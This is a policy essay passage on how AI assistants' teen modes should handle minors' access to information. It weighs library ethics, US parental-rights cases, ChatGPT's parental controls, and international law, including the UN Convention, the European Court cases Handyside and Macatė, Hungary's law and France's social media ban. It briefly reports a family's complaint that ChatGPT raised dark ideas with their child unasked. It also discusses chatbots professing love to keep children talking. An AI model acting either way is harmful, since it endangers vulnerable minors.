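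The same could be said of any age limit, including the one for driving. Librarians therefore also need to show that wrongly refusing information does harm. The ALA says that denying people information can be harmful, but it cites no studies to support this in its policy on minors. The claim is convincing for facts about contraception or abuse, where ignorance is obviously harmful, and weaker for material that a reader would hardly miss.

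Restrictions also fall hardest on people who have nowhere else to find information. ALA's *Internet Filtering* argues that filters widen the gap between those who can pay for their own internet access and those who rely on a library or school. The association also objects to permission slips, because some minors have no parent available to sign them. California's SB 1119 creates the same difficulty, since only a linked parent can lift its two-hour daily limit. A teenager with a good laptop may get around a teen mode by running a model on it, but one who shares an old phone with his sister probably can't.

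The third reason is confidentiality. People may not ask about a sensitive subject if they think someone will find out, so ALA treats privacy as a condition of free inquiry. ALA's *Privacy* extends confidentiality to the questions people ask librarians as well as the books they borrow, and ALA says minors have the right to use a library without anyone monitoring them. Krug describes a case from Decatur, Texas, in which a district attorney investigating the abandonment of a child demanded the names of everyone who had borrowed a book on childbirth in the previous nine months. The police had no evidence that the person they wanted had used a library. The library's director refused to give the names, and in 1990 a judge sided with the library.

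A boy who wonders whether he is gay can read about it in the library without leaving a record. If he asks ChatGPT, he sends his question to a company that can sometimes alert a parent whose account is linked to his. His question should not trigger an alert, but he may not be sure of that. Age verification raises a related problem for adults, who may have to identify themselves to use the unrestricted assistant. ALA makes a similar complaint about web filters, because people who want a website unblocked must identify themselves and reveal what interests them.

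Confidentiality is harder to defend when a teenager is in danger. A company that never examined conversations could not notice that a boy had been talking about suicide for months. Librarians rarely face this problem, because they don't spend months in private conversation with one reader.

### Selecting, labelling and restricting

Libraries still tailor much of what they do to age. They have children's rooms, story hours and low shelves of picture books, and the ALA itself asks for "developmentally appropriate collections". It reconciles this with Article V by distinguishing between what helps readers find material and what stops them from getting it.

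Selection is the choice of what to buy. No library can afford everything, and ALA's *Access to Resources and Services in the School Library* treats choosing and discarding books as an ongoing part of a school librarian's job. A primary school library does not need to stock organic chemistry textbooks. But ALA objects when a public library declines to buy a book because minors might see it, since this also keeps the book from adults.

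A label can guide readers or put them off. ALA's *Labeling and Rating Systems* treats a "mystery" sticker as a neutral aid, but a label meant to warn or discourage as prejudicial. ALA's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* applies this distinction strictly. It says a library should not add "contains mild violence" to a graphic novel's catalogue record, because doing so assumes that everyone in the community objects to the same things. ALA also advises against arranging a library by reading level, partly because struggling readers may avoid books they can manage if their friends will see the label.

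A library restricts access when it keeps some readers from material it owns. ALA's *Restricted Access to Library Materials* gives locked cases and "adults only" sections as examples, and warns that people may be too embarrassed to ask for a book. A children's room doesn't restrict access, because a ten-year-old can also take books from the adult shelves.

Each of these practices has a rough equivalent in an AI assistant.

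| Library practice | ALA's view | Nearest equivalent in an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to stock for everyone | Accepts it | A rule for users of all ages, such as giving no instructions for suicide |
| A children's room that readers may leave | Accepts it | A simpler first answer, with the full one available on request |
| A "mystery" sticker | Accepts it | A reminder that the user is talking to an AI |
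| A note about violent content | Opposes it | A warning placed before an answer |
| An adults-only shelf | Opposes it | A refusal that only minors receive |

The ALA's rule on warnings seems too strict for an assistant. If an assistant warns a fourteen-year-old that an account of a massacre is upsetting, she can still read it, and the warning may help her decide when to do so.

### The reference interview

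Librarians also answer questions, and this work is closer to an AI assistant's than managing a collection is. In a reference interview, the librarian talks briefly with a reader to find out what he needs, because his first question is often vaguer than the need behind it. A boy who asks for "something about drugs" may be writing a school report or worrying about his brother. The librarian asks what he would like to know, looks for sources with him and checks that the sources have answered his question. Reader's advisory applies the same method to reading for pleasure, starting from books the reader has enjoyed.

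The first principle of ALA's Code of Ethics, set out in ALA's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies*, commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". A librarian can meet that commitment while giving a nine-year-old and a surgeon very different sources. Until 2025, ALA said that each user's needs "must be determined on an individual basis". ALA now tells libraries to avoid deciding what is appropriate for each person. A librarian can follow both instructions by finding out what a reader wants without deciding whether the reader should have it.

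In its Q&A, ALA also accepts that a librarian may leave a book off a recommended list for advanced young readers because its content is too mature for them. The book stays on the shelf, and a child who asks can still borrow it.

An assistant could work in much the same way. Suppose a teenager asks how much alcohol is dangerous. The assistant could ask whether someone has been drinking now, because if a friend is unconscious, the answer should begin with calling an ambulance. If the question is for a health class, it can give the figures. Either way, the assistant adapts to the situation without withholding anything because of the teenager's age.

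ALA does not want assistants to take over this work. Its governing council approved the *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* on 28 June 2026 by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). The guidance tells libraries not to replace reference staff or reader's advisers with chatbots, and asks librarians to use the reference interview to teach people how to check what an AI tells them. It opposes AI tools that suppress or label library materials in ways that undermine intellectual freedom. Its only mention of children concerns the federal privacy laws that school librarians must consider, and it takes no position on teen modes. IFLA's 2025 guidance, Cox and De Brasdefer's *IFLA AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI*, proposes library values as an ethical guide for engaging with AI. Applying Article V to ChatGPT for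 Teens is therefore an inference from library ethics that ALA has not endorsed.

### Which practice a teen mode resembles

Refusing to answer a question only when a minor asks it is like keeping a library book on a locked shelf. The company cannot defend the refusal as selection, meaning a library's choice of what to stock, because the assistant gives the answer to adults. Softer answers are harder to classify. They resemble a librarian's recommendation of a gentler book, except that the library's other books remain in view and a teenager may never learn what the assistant left out.

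A child can get more detail from an assistant by asking a follow-up question, much as she could take another book from a library shelf. Suppose a thirteen-year-old asks whether condoms always work and gets a short, plain answer. If she then asks for the failure rates and receives the same figures an adult would get, the assistant has only adapted its wording for a child. If it tells her to ask a trusted adult instead, it has restricted her access to information. OpenAI's published principles permit either response.

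An assistant can also leave something out without telling the reader, and unlike a locked case, the omission is invisible to her. ALA calls the removal of passages from a library's books expurgation and considers it a violation of the Library Bill of Rights. An assistant that says it has given a shorter answer and offers the rest avoids most of this problem.

The comparison with librarians is limited, though, because they rarely write the answers they give. A librarian who hands over a book does not vouch for it. ChatGPT writes its own replies, which makes OpenAI more like an author or publisher. Publishers often write for particular ages, and librarians accept that a children's encyclopaedia has less about sex than an adult one, but they object when a child who wants the adult one cannot have it. Their ethics would allow a teen mode to give a simpler answer first, as long as it gives a fuller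 one when the teenager asks for more.

Librarians' ethics offer almost no support for companion features. A librarian who told a fourteen-year-old that he loved her would lose his job, and few people would call that censorship. Someone who believes in equal access to information can therefore support California's ban on chatbots expressing romantic interest in children. Fiction is a harder case. A library would lend the same girl a romance novel, so on this view an assistant should be able to discuss the novel with her, and perhaps help her write one, without acting as her romantic partner.

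### Critics of the rule

Conservative groups have long argued that ALA goes too far. In 2000 AFA Journal, the magazine of the Christian campaign group American Family Association, accused ALA of believing that all information, "including pornography, is good" and should be available to everyone regardless of age. *Conference teaches librarians to defend ALA policy, resist Internet filtering* misstates the policy, since ALA accepts the law on obscenity and expects librarians to choose their collections carefully.

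But that reply works better for books than for the internet. Open shelves are fairly safe for children partly because librarians choose the books, whereas they don't choose what is on the web. An assistant is more like the web, because it can write about almost anything on request. Companies that adopted equal access without anything like a librarian's selection would be following only part of the professional model.

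Librarians also disagree among themselves. Sarah Houghton-Jan, writing on *Internet Filtering* in an ALA journal, called filtering a divisive issue on which there was "no middle ground". A 1996 issue of *Library Trends* opened with a critique of the Library Bill of Rights. Krug admitted that individual librarians sometimes compromise by removing books, labelling them or quietly not buying them. Marjorie Fiske found the same habit in her 1959 study of California's school and public libraries, where nearly a fifth of the librarians she interviewed routinely avoided buying anything they knew to be controversial.

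One explanation is that the rule is too demanding. A children's librarian who tells a seven-year-old that a graphic memoir of war might be frightening is arguably doing her job well, yet ALA's policy discourages the remark. Defenders of the rule can answer that Fiske's librarians were avoiding controversy rather than judging what a child could handle. ALA warns libraries against using age as an excuse to avoid objections, and an AI company facing lawsuits has the same temptation. That temptation is a good reason for a strict rule against withholding information, but a much weaker reason to object to a kind warning.

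ALA would leave the decision about the seven-year-old to her parents. It holds that only parents or guardians should restrict what their own children read, and it asks libraries not to take over that role. This is fairly practical in a library, where a parent can come along or look at the books a child brings home. After a child talks to an AI assistant, a parent has no similar way to check unless the company provides one, and a company that showed parents every conversation would take away the privacy that ALA says minors should have.

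## The case for letting parents decide

Librarians would let parents set their own children's limits, and AI companies and legislatures could do the same. On this view, parents should choose how strict a teenager's assistant is, because they live with the results and know things the assistant may not, such as a past eating disorder. Families also disagree about sex, religion and when childhood should end, so a company that sets the same rules for every fourteen-year-old will overrule some families.

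If parents get to decide, a mother may forbid her son to discuss sex with ChatGPT, but she may also give him the adult version.

### The constitutional right of parents

American courts have protected parents' authority for about a century. Oregon passed a law requiring nearly all children between 8 and 16 to attend public school, and two private schools sued. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court ruled against Oregon, holding that a state has no general power to "standardize its children" by making them all learn from public teachers. The Court based the parents' right on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking away liberty without due process of law.

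The right has limits. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Court upheld the conviction of a guardian who had let her nine-year-old niece sell religious magazines on the street in breach of child labour law.

In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered a Washington statute that let anyone ask a court at any time for visits with a child, and let the judge grant visits that were in the child's best interest. Tommie Granville had offered her late partner's parents one day a month with her two daughters, but a judge ordered a weekend a month plus a week each summer. The Court ruled the order unconstitutional, though no single opinion had a majority. Four justices reasoned that the law presumes fit parents act in their children's interests, whereas the judge had made Granville prove that more visits would be bad for the girls. Washington's supreme court had gone further,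 saying that parents, not judges, should choose whether to expose children to "certain people or ideas".

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, parents made this argument about storybooks used in schools. Montgomery County, Maryland, approved five storybooks with gay or transgender themes for pupils aged about 5 to 11, and expected teachers to use them. At first, schools told parents in advance and let children miss the lessons. In March 2023 the school board ended both practices, partly because schools were struggling with the number of opt-out requests. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. The Supreme Court (2025) held, by six votes to three, that they were likely to win. It said that until the appeals ended, the board should notify these parents before using the books and excuse their children.

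Under the majority's test, a public school burdens parents' religious freedom if it requires instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. The school must then satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and a policy drawn narrowly to achieve it. The board could not meet that standard, partly because it already let pupils opt out of sex education. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, would have protected parents only where the government compels or pressures people to violate their beliefs.

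### What *Mahmoud* did not decide

The parents in *Mahmoud* won the right to take their own children out of a lesson, but no control over what the other children read. The majority said that an opt-out would give them "no substantive control over the curriculum itself".

The Court also did not decide what a school must do about books in its library. The parents objected to required instruction, and a pupil who picks up a storybook by herself has not received any. Later, in December 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts told a school district to make reasonable efforts to keep a five-year-old kindergartener from certain books "in the classroom or any other school setting", which arguably includes the library, according to Religion Clause's *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision* (2025). But the order covers only that child, and the books remain available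 to other pupils.

The ruling's reasoning may also apply less strongly to ChatGPT's teenage users, who are at least 13. The Court said it might treat requirements for high school students differently, and ACLU of Rhode Island's *Education in Rhode Island After Mahmoud v. Taylor* points to the pupils' youth as a probable limit on the ruling. A parent whose objection is not religious would need a different legal argument.

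None of this binds OpenAI, because parents' constitutional rights, like readers' rights, restrict only government. *Mahmoud* could apply if a public school made an AI assistant part of its required lessons. The school would then have trouble giving parents notice, because nobody knows in advance what an assistant will say to a pupil.

In March 2026, in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, the Court extended the argument beyond lessons. California's policies barred schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition at school unless the child agreed. The Court let a lower court's order against those policies take effect during the appeal, for parents who objected to them. It said that parents, religious or not, have a right not to be "shut out" of decisions about their children's mental health. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had rushed a difficult question. The ruling is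 provisional and concerns only what a state may hide from parents.

### Restricting one child or every child

People sometimes use "parental control" to describe both a father banning ChatGPT for his son after nine in the evening and a legislature banning it for all minors unless a parent consents. In the second case, the state makes the decision for every family, including those where the parents would never have objected, and parents can only reverse it. Justice Antonin Scalia drew this distinction in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, writing for the Court that laws of the second kind impose the government's authority "subject only to a parental veto". An Ohio law requiring parental consent for children's social media accounts later raised the same issue.

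Parents can lift California's two-hour daily limit on companion chatbots if they know about the setting and have time to change it. For other parents, the legislature has decided. A law could instead require companies to offer the limit but keep it off until a parent turns it on. That would give parents the same power without restricting anyone else's child.

OpenAI has made a similar choice to California's, but gives parents less room to relax it. Parents can customise the teenage settings further, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), but they can remove very few of them.

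### What ChatGPT lets parents control

A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one invites the other and the other accepts. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings the parent can then manage. The parent can set quiet hours, a single period when ChatGPT is blocked, and can make new chats start in Study Mode. The parent can also turn off voice conversations, image creation, memory of past chats, or the browser that ChatGPT uses to visit public websites. The teenager cannot change these settings while the accounts are linked, but can unlink them at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent.

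The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is the closest to a control on information. It turns on when a parent and teenager link their accounts, and it adds safeguards against graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. A parent may be able to turn it off, but the account remains a teenager's account and OpenAI's other restrictions can still apply. A mother who thinks her seventeen-year-old is ready for the adult assistant therefore cannot give it to him through these controls. The listed settings also do not let a parent block a chosen subject, such as contraception or homosexuality.

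Parents cannot read the conversations, but they receive alerts in a few situations. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers agree that the teenager may be in acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by text, email or phone notification. The alert includes sources of help and only as much detail as the parent needs to support the child. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for accounts that it bans over violent activity. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025, since updated) says that fiction, gaming or political discussion should not trigger these alerts. In August OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders.

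These tools give parents more say over when and how a teenager uses ChatGPT than over what it tells her. Someone who believes firmly in parental authority could fairly complain that OpenAI still makes the main decisions, including to keep the conversations private.

### How many families use such controls

There appears to be no public count of families with linked ChatGPT accounts, but social media companies have offered similar tools for longer. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, which owns Snapchat, told senators in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The Washington Post reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

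Parents report using controls more when asked about them in general. In a 2016 Pew Research Center report, 39% of parents of teenagers said they used a tool to block, filter or monitor what their child did online. That figure covers every kind of device and software, and parents may overstate how careful they are. All three figures predate ChatGPT's controls, and news of the lawsuits against OpenAI may have made parents more eager to use them.

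To set up the controls, parents need their own ChatGPT account to link to their child's, as Consumer Reports pointed out. The teenager also has to cooperate. Families that manage this probably talk to each other more than most, so the alerts may be least likely to reach the parents who know least about their children. If take-up is similar to Snapchat's, letting parents decide will in practice leave nearly every teenager with whatever default the company or the state has chosen.

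### Teenagers who cannot ask their parents

Some teenagers need information because of how their parents treat them. A girl whose father hits her needs to know whom she can call, and a gay boy in a hostile family may have no adult he can safely ask. If their parents could decide what an assistant tells them, or read what they ask it, these teenagers would lose help that their parents have failed to provide.

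The best evidence on what such teenagers do comes from sexual health clinics. Diane Reddy, Raymond Fleming and Carolyne Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (JAMA, 2002). They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives. Forty-seven percent said they would stop using all of the clinic's sexual health services, and another 12% said they would give up some services or delay tests or treatment for infections. Almost none of these girls said they would also stop having sex.

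Many parents already know that their daughters use these clinics, however. In 2005 Rachel Jones and colleagues reported in the same journal that 60% of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics around the country said a parent knew they were there. Of the girls whose parents knew, 79% would still have come for prescription contraceptives if the clinic had to notify their parents, compared with only about 30% of the girls whose parents did not know. Compulsory notification would therefore be most likely to drive away the girls who had no parent to talk to.

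Both studies recorded what girls said they would do, which may differ from what they would have done, and neither could include girls too worried to visit a clinic. A later national survey partly fills that gap. *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in 2017, found that 22.6% of sexually experienced 15-to-17-year-olds would not seek sexual health care because their parents might find out. Among 20-to-22-year-olds on a parent's insurance, the figure was 8.2%. Privacy was also associated with better care. Of the 15-to-17-year-olds who had spent time alone with a doctor or nurse in the past year, 71.1% had received a sexual risk assessment, compared with 36.6% of those who had not. Doctors who make time to see teenagers alone may be more thorough in general, so privacy might not explain the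 whole difference.

Teenagers can be put off seeking care even when nobody plans to tell their parents. State laws let minors consent to some treatment themselves, but many teenagers interviewed for *Barriers to sexual and reproductive care* (2022) feared that their parents would find out or did not realise that they could get care without permission. A manager at a youth service said that callers with questions about HIV tests first asked, "Do my parents have to know?"

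Asking ChatGPT a question is easier than visiting a clinic, but teenagers may have the same fear of being found out. Giving parents full transcripts would probably deter many of the same teenagers who would avoid a clinic. An assistant that lets parents see only some things should tell teenagers in plain words what their parents can see, before they need to ask.

### When a parent needs to know

Complete confidentiality is hardest to defend when a child is suicidal, because a parent can protect the child in ways an assistant cannot. A father who knows his daughter is suicidal can lock away medicines and guns, take her to a doctor and stay with her overnight.

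Parents often do not know that their child has thought about suicide. In *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* (2019), Jason Jones and colleagues compared the answers of 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 with those of a parent. Of the adolescents who reported having thought about killing themselves, half had a parent who was unaware of it.

One couple in the California case, whom the Supreme Court calls the Poes, had a daughter whose school hid from them that she was living as a boy there. They found out only after she attempted suicide at the start of eighth grade. The Court's account does not say that the school knew she was suicidal, and no one can know whether telling her parents earlier would have prevented the attempt or made things worse at home. The case shows how much parents can miss, but it is weaker evidence for telling them everything a child wants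 to keep private.

An alert about suicide is easier to defend, because the danger is immediate and the parent learns little else. But a boy who expects one may unlink his account, choose his words more carefully or move to a chatbot that has no alerts, and then neither his parents nor OpenAI's reviewers will find out that he is in danger. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether such alerts prevent more harm than they cause.

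Some teenagers are in danger from their parents. The Court accepted in *Mirabelli* that a state could withhold information from parents who would respond with abuse, and California's SB 1119 makes a similar exception. A reviewer who sees only a chat will find it hard to apply such an exception. If a boy writes that he wants to die but does not mention that his father beats him, the alert may go to his father. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. OpenAI lets adults choose a trusted contact for the same kind of emergency but does not offer minors that option.

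## The case for protecting children without withholding information

Supporters of stricter defaults, equal access and parental choice all treat a teen mode as a single setting to turn up or down. A fourth view is that companies should set separate rules for the different things an assistant does. On this view, an assistant should explain things to a thirteen-year-old in words she can follow and never act as her boyfriend or best friend, but it should still answer her questions.

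Suppose a thirteen-year-old asks whether a girl can get pregnant the first time she has sex. The assistant might give an adult a paragraph on ovulation, with percentages. It would give the thirteen-year-old a plain yes, a short explanation and information on where to get contraception or a test, and it would add the percentages if she asked. It would not simulate affection by calling her sweetheart or saying it had missed her.

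A restriction on information prevents a minor from getting a fact or an idea from the assistant, however she asks. A restriction on companion features changes the role the assistant plays without withholding any facts. New York's rules against flattery and claims to have feelings mostly restrict companion features. Using shorter sentences or a gentler opening changes only the assistant's manner, as long as the minor can still get the fuller answer.

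Librarians would accept much of this approach, though their policies discourage them from considering a reader's age at all. A father who wants to keep his son from reading about homosexuality would like it less, because it leaves the information available even when a parent objects.

### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

This view has its firmest legal basis in the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). Six of its articles bear on what an assistant should tell the young:

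- Article 3 makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official actions concerning children.
- Article 5 protects parents' right to guide a child, in a manner consistent with the child's "evolving capacities".
- Article 12 entitles children to express their views on matters that affect them, and to have adults give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.
- Article 13 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds.
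- Article 16 protects children's privacy and correspondence from arbitrary or unlawful interference.
- Article 17 requires governments to ensure that children can get information from diverse sources, and to encourage guidelines that protect them from harmful material.

"Evolving capacities" means that children gradually take over the exercise of their rights as they come to understand more. Under Article 5 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the right to information belongs to the child, and her parents guide her in using it, less and less as she grows. The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights* (2021) applies this principle to digital technology, including AI, and says that children's competence develops "unevenly across areas of skill and activity". Steinberg's research on adolescents also supports this.

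Article 13 lets a government restrict information only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Committee adds that any restriction must be proportionate. If a government barred minors from asking an assistant about drugs, legality would require it to publish the rule in terms clear enough for people to know what it covers. To establish necessity, it would have to show that the rule serves one of the listed purposes and that a milder measure, such as adding advice about overdoses, would not be enough. Proportionality would require it to weigh the harm the rule prevents against the harm it causes, for example to a girl who wants to know whether her brother's pills could kill him.

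Article 13's list of grounds for restricting expression does not mention protecting children from what they read, though "public health or morals" partly covers this. Article 17 deals with harmful material directly, but it requires governments only to encourage guidelines, and to bear Article 13 in mind when they do.

None of this binds OpenAI or gives a teenager in Ohio a claim in court. The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but has never ratified it, while 196 states have, according to *The best interests of the child*. The Convention also places its duties on governments. The Committee wants those governments to make companies assess how their products affect children's rights and publish the results, so an American company could face such demands abroad. In the United States, the Convention can only serve as a standard of comparison.

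### What the UN and the European Commission advise

The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries before it wrote the general comment, which is authoritative advice but does not bind governments. The Committee's position on filters and other content controls is close to the fourth view. It says these controls "should not be used to restrict children's access to information", only to keep harmful material from reaching children.

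This advice is less firm than it sounds, because somebody still has to decide what is harmful. A school board that believes novels about gay teenagers damage children could block them and claim to have followed the advice. The Committee limits this by opposing discrimination against gay and transgender children, among others. It also wants the reasons for any restriction explained to children in language they can understand. If an assistant lists a fourteen-year-old's options in pregnancy and silently omits abortion, it fails that requirement whether or not the omission was justified.

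The Committee is stricter about emotional influence. It asks governments to ensure that automated systems are not used to "affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". This makes more sense as a rule against manipulation, which the Committee discusses in the same paragraph, than as a ban on all influence. A ban on all influence would cover a chatbot that professes love to keep a child talking, but it would also cover an assistant that calms a frightened boy and urges him to ring a crisis line, which the Committee can hardly have meant to forbid.

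UNICEF's guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, sets ten requirements for governments and companies. They cover inclusion and children's development as well as safety and privacy. A company that kept children safe by refusing to serve anyone under 18 would do badly on inclusion, so the guidance offers little support for an 18-and-over rule like Claude's.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 28 requires platforms that are accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply. Most of the advice concerns design. Platforms should make minors' accounts private by default and switch off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay.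 They should not activate AI chatbots automatically for minors or entice minors to use them. The Commission recommends its strictest measure, age verification, mainly for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling.

The guidelines clearly apply to a chatbot built into a social network. They apply less clearly to a standalone assistant, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' material to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT isn't spread to the public.

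### *Handyside* and *Macatė*

The European Court of Human Rights applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society. Two of the Court's cases concern books written for children.

Richard Handyside, a London publisher, printed an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for schoolchildren aged 12 and over. Of its 208 pages, 26 dealt with sex, including contraception, abortion and homosexuality. Police seized more than 1,000 copies in 1971, and English courts convicted him of possessing obscene books for publication (European Court of Human Rights, *Handyside case*, 1976). The European Court also ruled against him, by 13 votes to one. The judges reasoned that Europe had no uniform conception of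 morals, so British courts were best placed to decide what might corrupt British children (EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook* has a short account). Lawyers call this leeway for national authorities the margin of appreciation.

The Court objected to passages in the book that children might take as encouragement to do harmful or even criminal things. One told pupils not to feel guilty about things they thought were right, such as smoking cannabis, just because their parents or teachers might disapprove. The Court did not object to the book's facts, which it accepted were generally correct and often useful.

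While his appeal in England was pending, Handyside cut or rewrote the lines that the prosecution had attacked. He published the new edition in November 1971, and the Director of Public Prosecutions in England announced that he would not prosecute it. In Scotland, the new edition led to a case against Handyside's firm. An Edinburgh court dismissed the case in December 1972, solely because the firm could not have had the guilty intent the offence required. The English decision suggests that an author can remove encouragement and keep the information, though Handyside found that he sometimes had to rewrite much more than the offending sentence.

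In 2013, a state university published *Amber Heart*, a book of six fairy tales by the Lithuanian children's author Neringa Dangvydė Macatė. In one, a prince marries a tailor, and in another, a princess marries a shoemaker's daughter. After complaints from a parents' association and eight members of parliament, the university withdrew the book from shops for a year, then resumed sales with a label warning that the contents could harm children under 14.

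In *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Lithuania had violated Article 10. The government said it wanted to protect children from sexually explicit material and from stories that ranked same-sex couples above others, but the judges found neither in the book. They concluded that the real aim was to keep children from seeing same-sex relationships as equivalent to different-sex ones, and that this could never be legitimate. They therefore did not need to ask whether labelling the book was a proportionate way to pursue that aim.

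Lithuania had argued that the label was only advice, which parents could ignore. The Court replied that parents would tend to trust an official warning, especially one that the state also used for violence and drugs. This gives some support to librarians who oppose warning labels. But the Court condemned restrictions based solely on sexual orientation, and left room for limits where there is some other reason to think the material unsuitable. The same reasoning would apply if a government required assistants to put a caution before any answer to a minor that mentioned a gay couple. A caution before a description of torture would be much easier to defend.

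### Blanket rules in Hungary and France

In 2021 Hungary passed a law that increased penalties for child abuse and restricted minors' access to material that portrays or promotes homosexuality or gender reassignment. The European Commission sued, with support from 15 member states and the European Parliament (Sorbán, 2026, *CJEU*). In April 2026 the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary on every ground.

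In *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that governments have some freedom to decide what may impair a minor's development where the EU has set no common rules. They may restrict services to protect children or to respect parents' convictions about education. But the court found that Hungary had discriminated by assuming that portrayals of homosexuality harm children whatever their content. It added that a government can keep unsuitable programmes from minors without discriminating.

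Hungary's appeal to parents' convictions failed, while the Maryland parents in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* won. The two results can be reconciled because those parents wanted their own children excused from lessons, whereas Hungary restricted what every family's children could see.

France tried to regulate by age rather than subject. Parliament passed a ban on social media for under-15s on 21 July 2026, which was due to apply first to new accounts that September, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). Opposition deputies sent the law to France's constitutional court before it took effect. In their application, the Socialist deputies acknowledged the danger, citing reports on the harm done by particular features, such as endless feeds (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

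The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the ban in its *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026). Its reasoning rests on French constitutional texts, including the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, but resembles the tests in the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The judges accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography and harassment could justify limits on their access. They objected that the ban covered services regardless of their features, content or dangers, including some with no established risks. The ban also took no account of a child's age, maturity or family, and gave informed parents no way to lift it. The judges therefore held that it was not suitable, necessary or proportionate.

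The Conseil constitutionnel also found fault with the social media ban's age checks, because everyone, adults included, would have had to prove their age, and Parliament had set no conditions to protect their privacy. A Sénat committee had warned that a flat ban might be unconstitutional and would override parents. Within a day of the ruling, the president's office promised a new draft, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026).

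The French law did not concern AI assistants, but California's SB 1119 would probably fare better under this reasoning than a ban would. SB 1119 targets particular features, and parents can change its time limits. But those limits apply whatever the topic, and a similar failure to distinguish by risk troubled the French judges. The ruling only partly supports the fourth view, because the judges wanted parents to be able to allow a child access but did not say that a child should have information against her parents' wishes.

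### When the same words inform and persuade

The fourth view depends on separating what an assistant tells a child from how it affects her. Critics can point out that the two are rarely easy to separate. Telling a distressed girl that many people her age cut themselves gives her a fact, but it may also make cutting seem normal.

Lithuania's inspectors said of *Amber Heart* that a fairy tale's simple and attractive form changes children's attitudes, and that tales showing same-sex couples as normal were "overly invasive, directive and manipulative". By that standard, nearly every good children's story is manipulative. The inspectors objected to this book because of the attitude it might encourage, so their complaint about its manner was really about its content. Governments can restrict information from AI in the same way, by banning "persuasive" answers but enforcing the ban only when the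 subject is sexuality.

One way to expose such a rule is to ask whether a minor can get the same fact or idea in another form. Handyside's revised edition passes this test reasonably well. The distressed girl loses nothing if she learns how common self-harm is from an answer that also explains why people stop. But if the assistant won't give her the figure however she words her question, it has withheld that information, even if it was kind throughout.

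It also matters who raised the subject. The Habib family complains that ChatGPT brought up dark ideas unasked. An assistant could explain what the Stoics thought about suicide to a fifteen-year-old who is studying them, without bringing it up again unprompted over several sessions. Considering who raised the subject wouldn't settle every case, since a boy in danger may ask for dark ideas himself. The assistant would then have to respond to the danger before discussing philosophy.

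Some information, such as the lethal dose of a drug, is dangerous to a suicidal teenager however it is worded, so this view needs an exception for a few facts. An exception that covers all ages, like OpenAI's rule on suicide instructions, doesn't single out minors. The harder cases are facts that adults can have but that might hurt some minors, such as how many calories a very restrictive diet allows.

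Persuasion can also be good for children. Parents would want an assistant to talk a sixteen-year-old out of driving home drunk. Article 13 protects ideas as well as facts, so a teenager who asks for the best argument for atheism, or for believing in God, should get a persuasive one. New York's ban on anything framed as the assistant's personal opinion needn't prevent this, because an assistant can set out an argument without claiming to believe it. The fourth view rules out a narrower practice, in which an assistant uses a pretended relationship to make a child believe or do something, for example by telling her that she would agree if she really loved it.

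Dropping companion features may have downsides too. A shy boy might find it easier to tell a friendly character that he thinks he is gay than to tell an impersonal assistant. An assistant can be warm without claiming to have feelings, but companies that fear lawsuits may remove the warmth as well.

### Whether the Convention gives answers

Lawyers have long complained that a child's "best interests" can mean almost anything. *The best interests of the child in the case law* (2022) examines that complaint and whether Article 3 of the Convention helps to resolve it. The drafting history of Article 3 suggests that it can help only to a limited extent. A 1959 UN declaration had made the child's best interests "the paramount consideration", and an early draft of the Convention did the same. The final text makes them "a primary consideration", which allows other interests to be weighed against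 them.

The Committee tells governments to consider children's right to information, their protection from harm and their own views together, without ranking them. The French legislature banned social media in the name of children's best interests, and the deputies who challenged the ban invoked the same principle.

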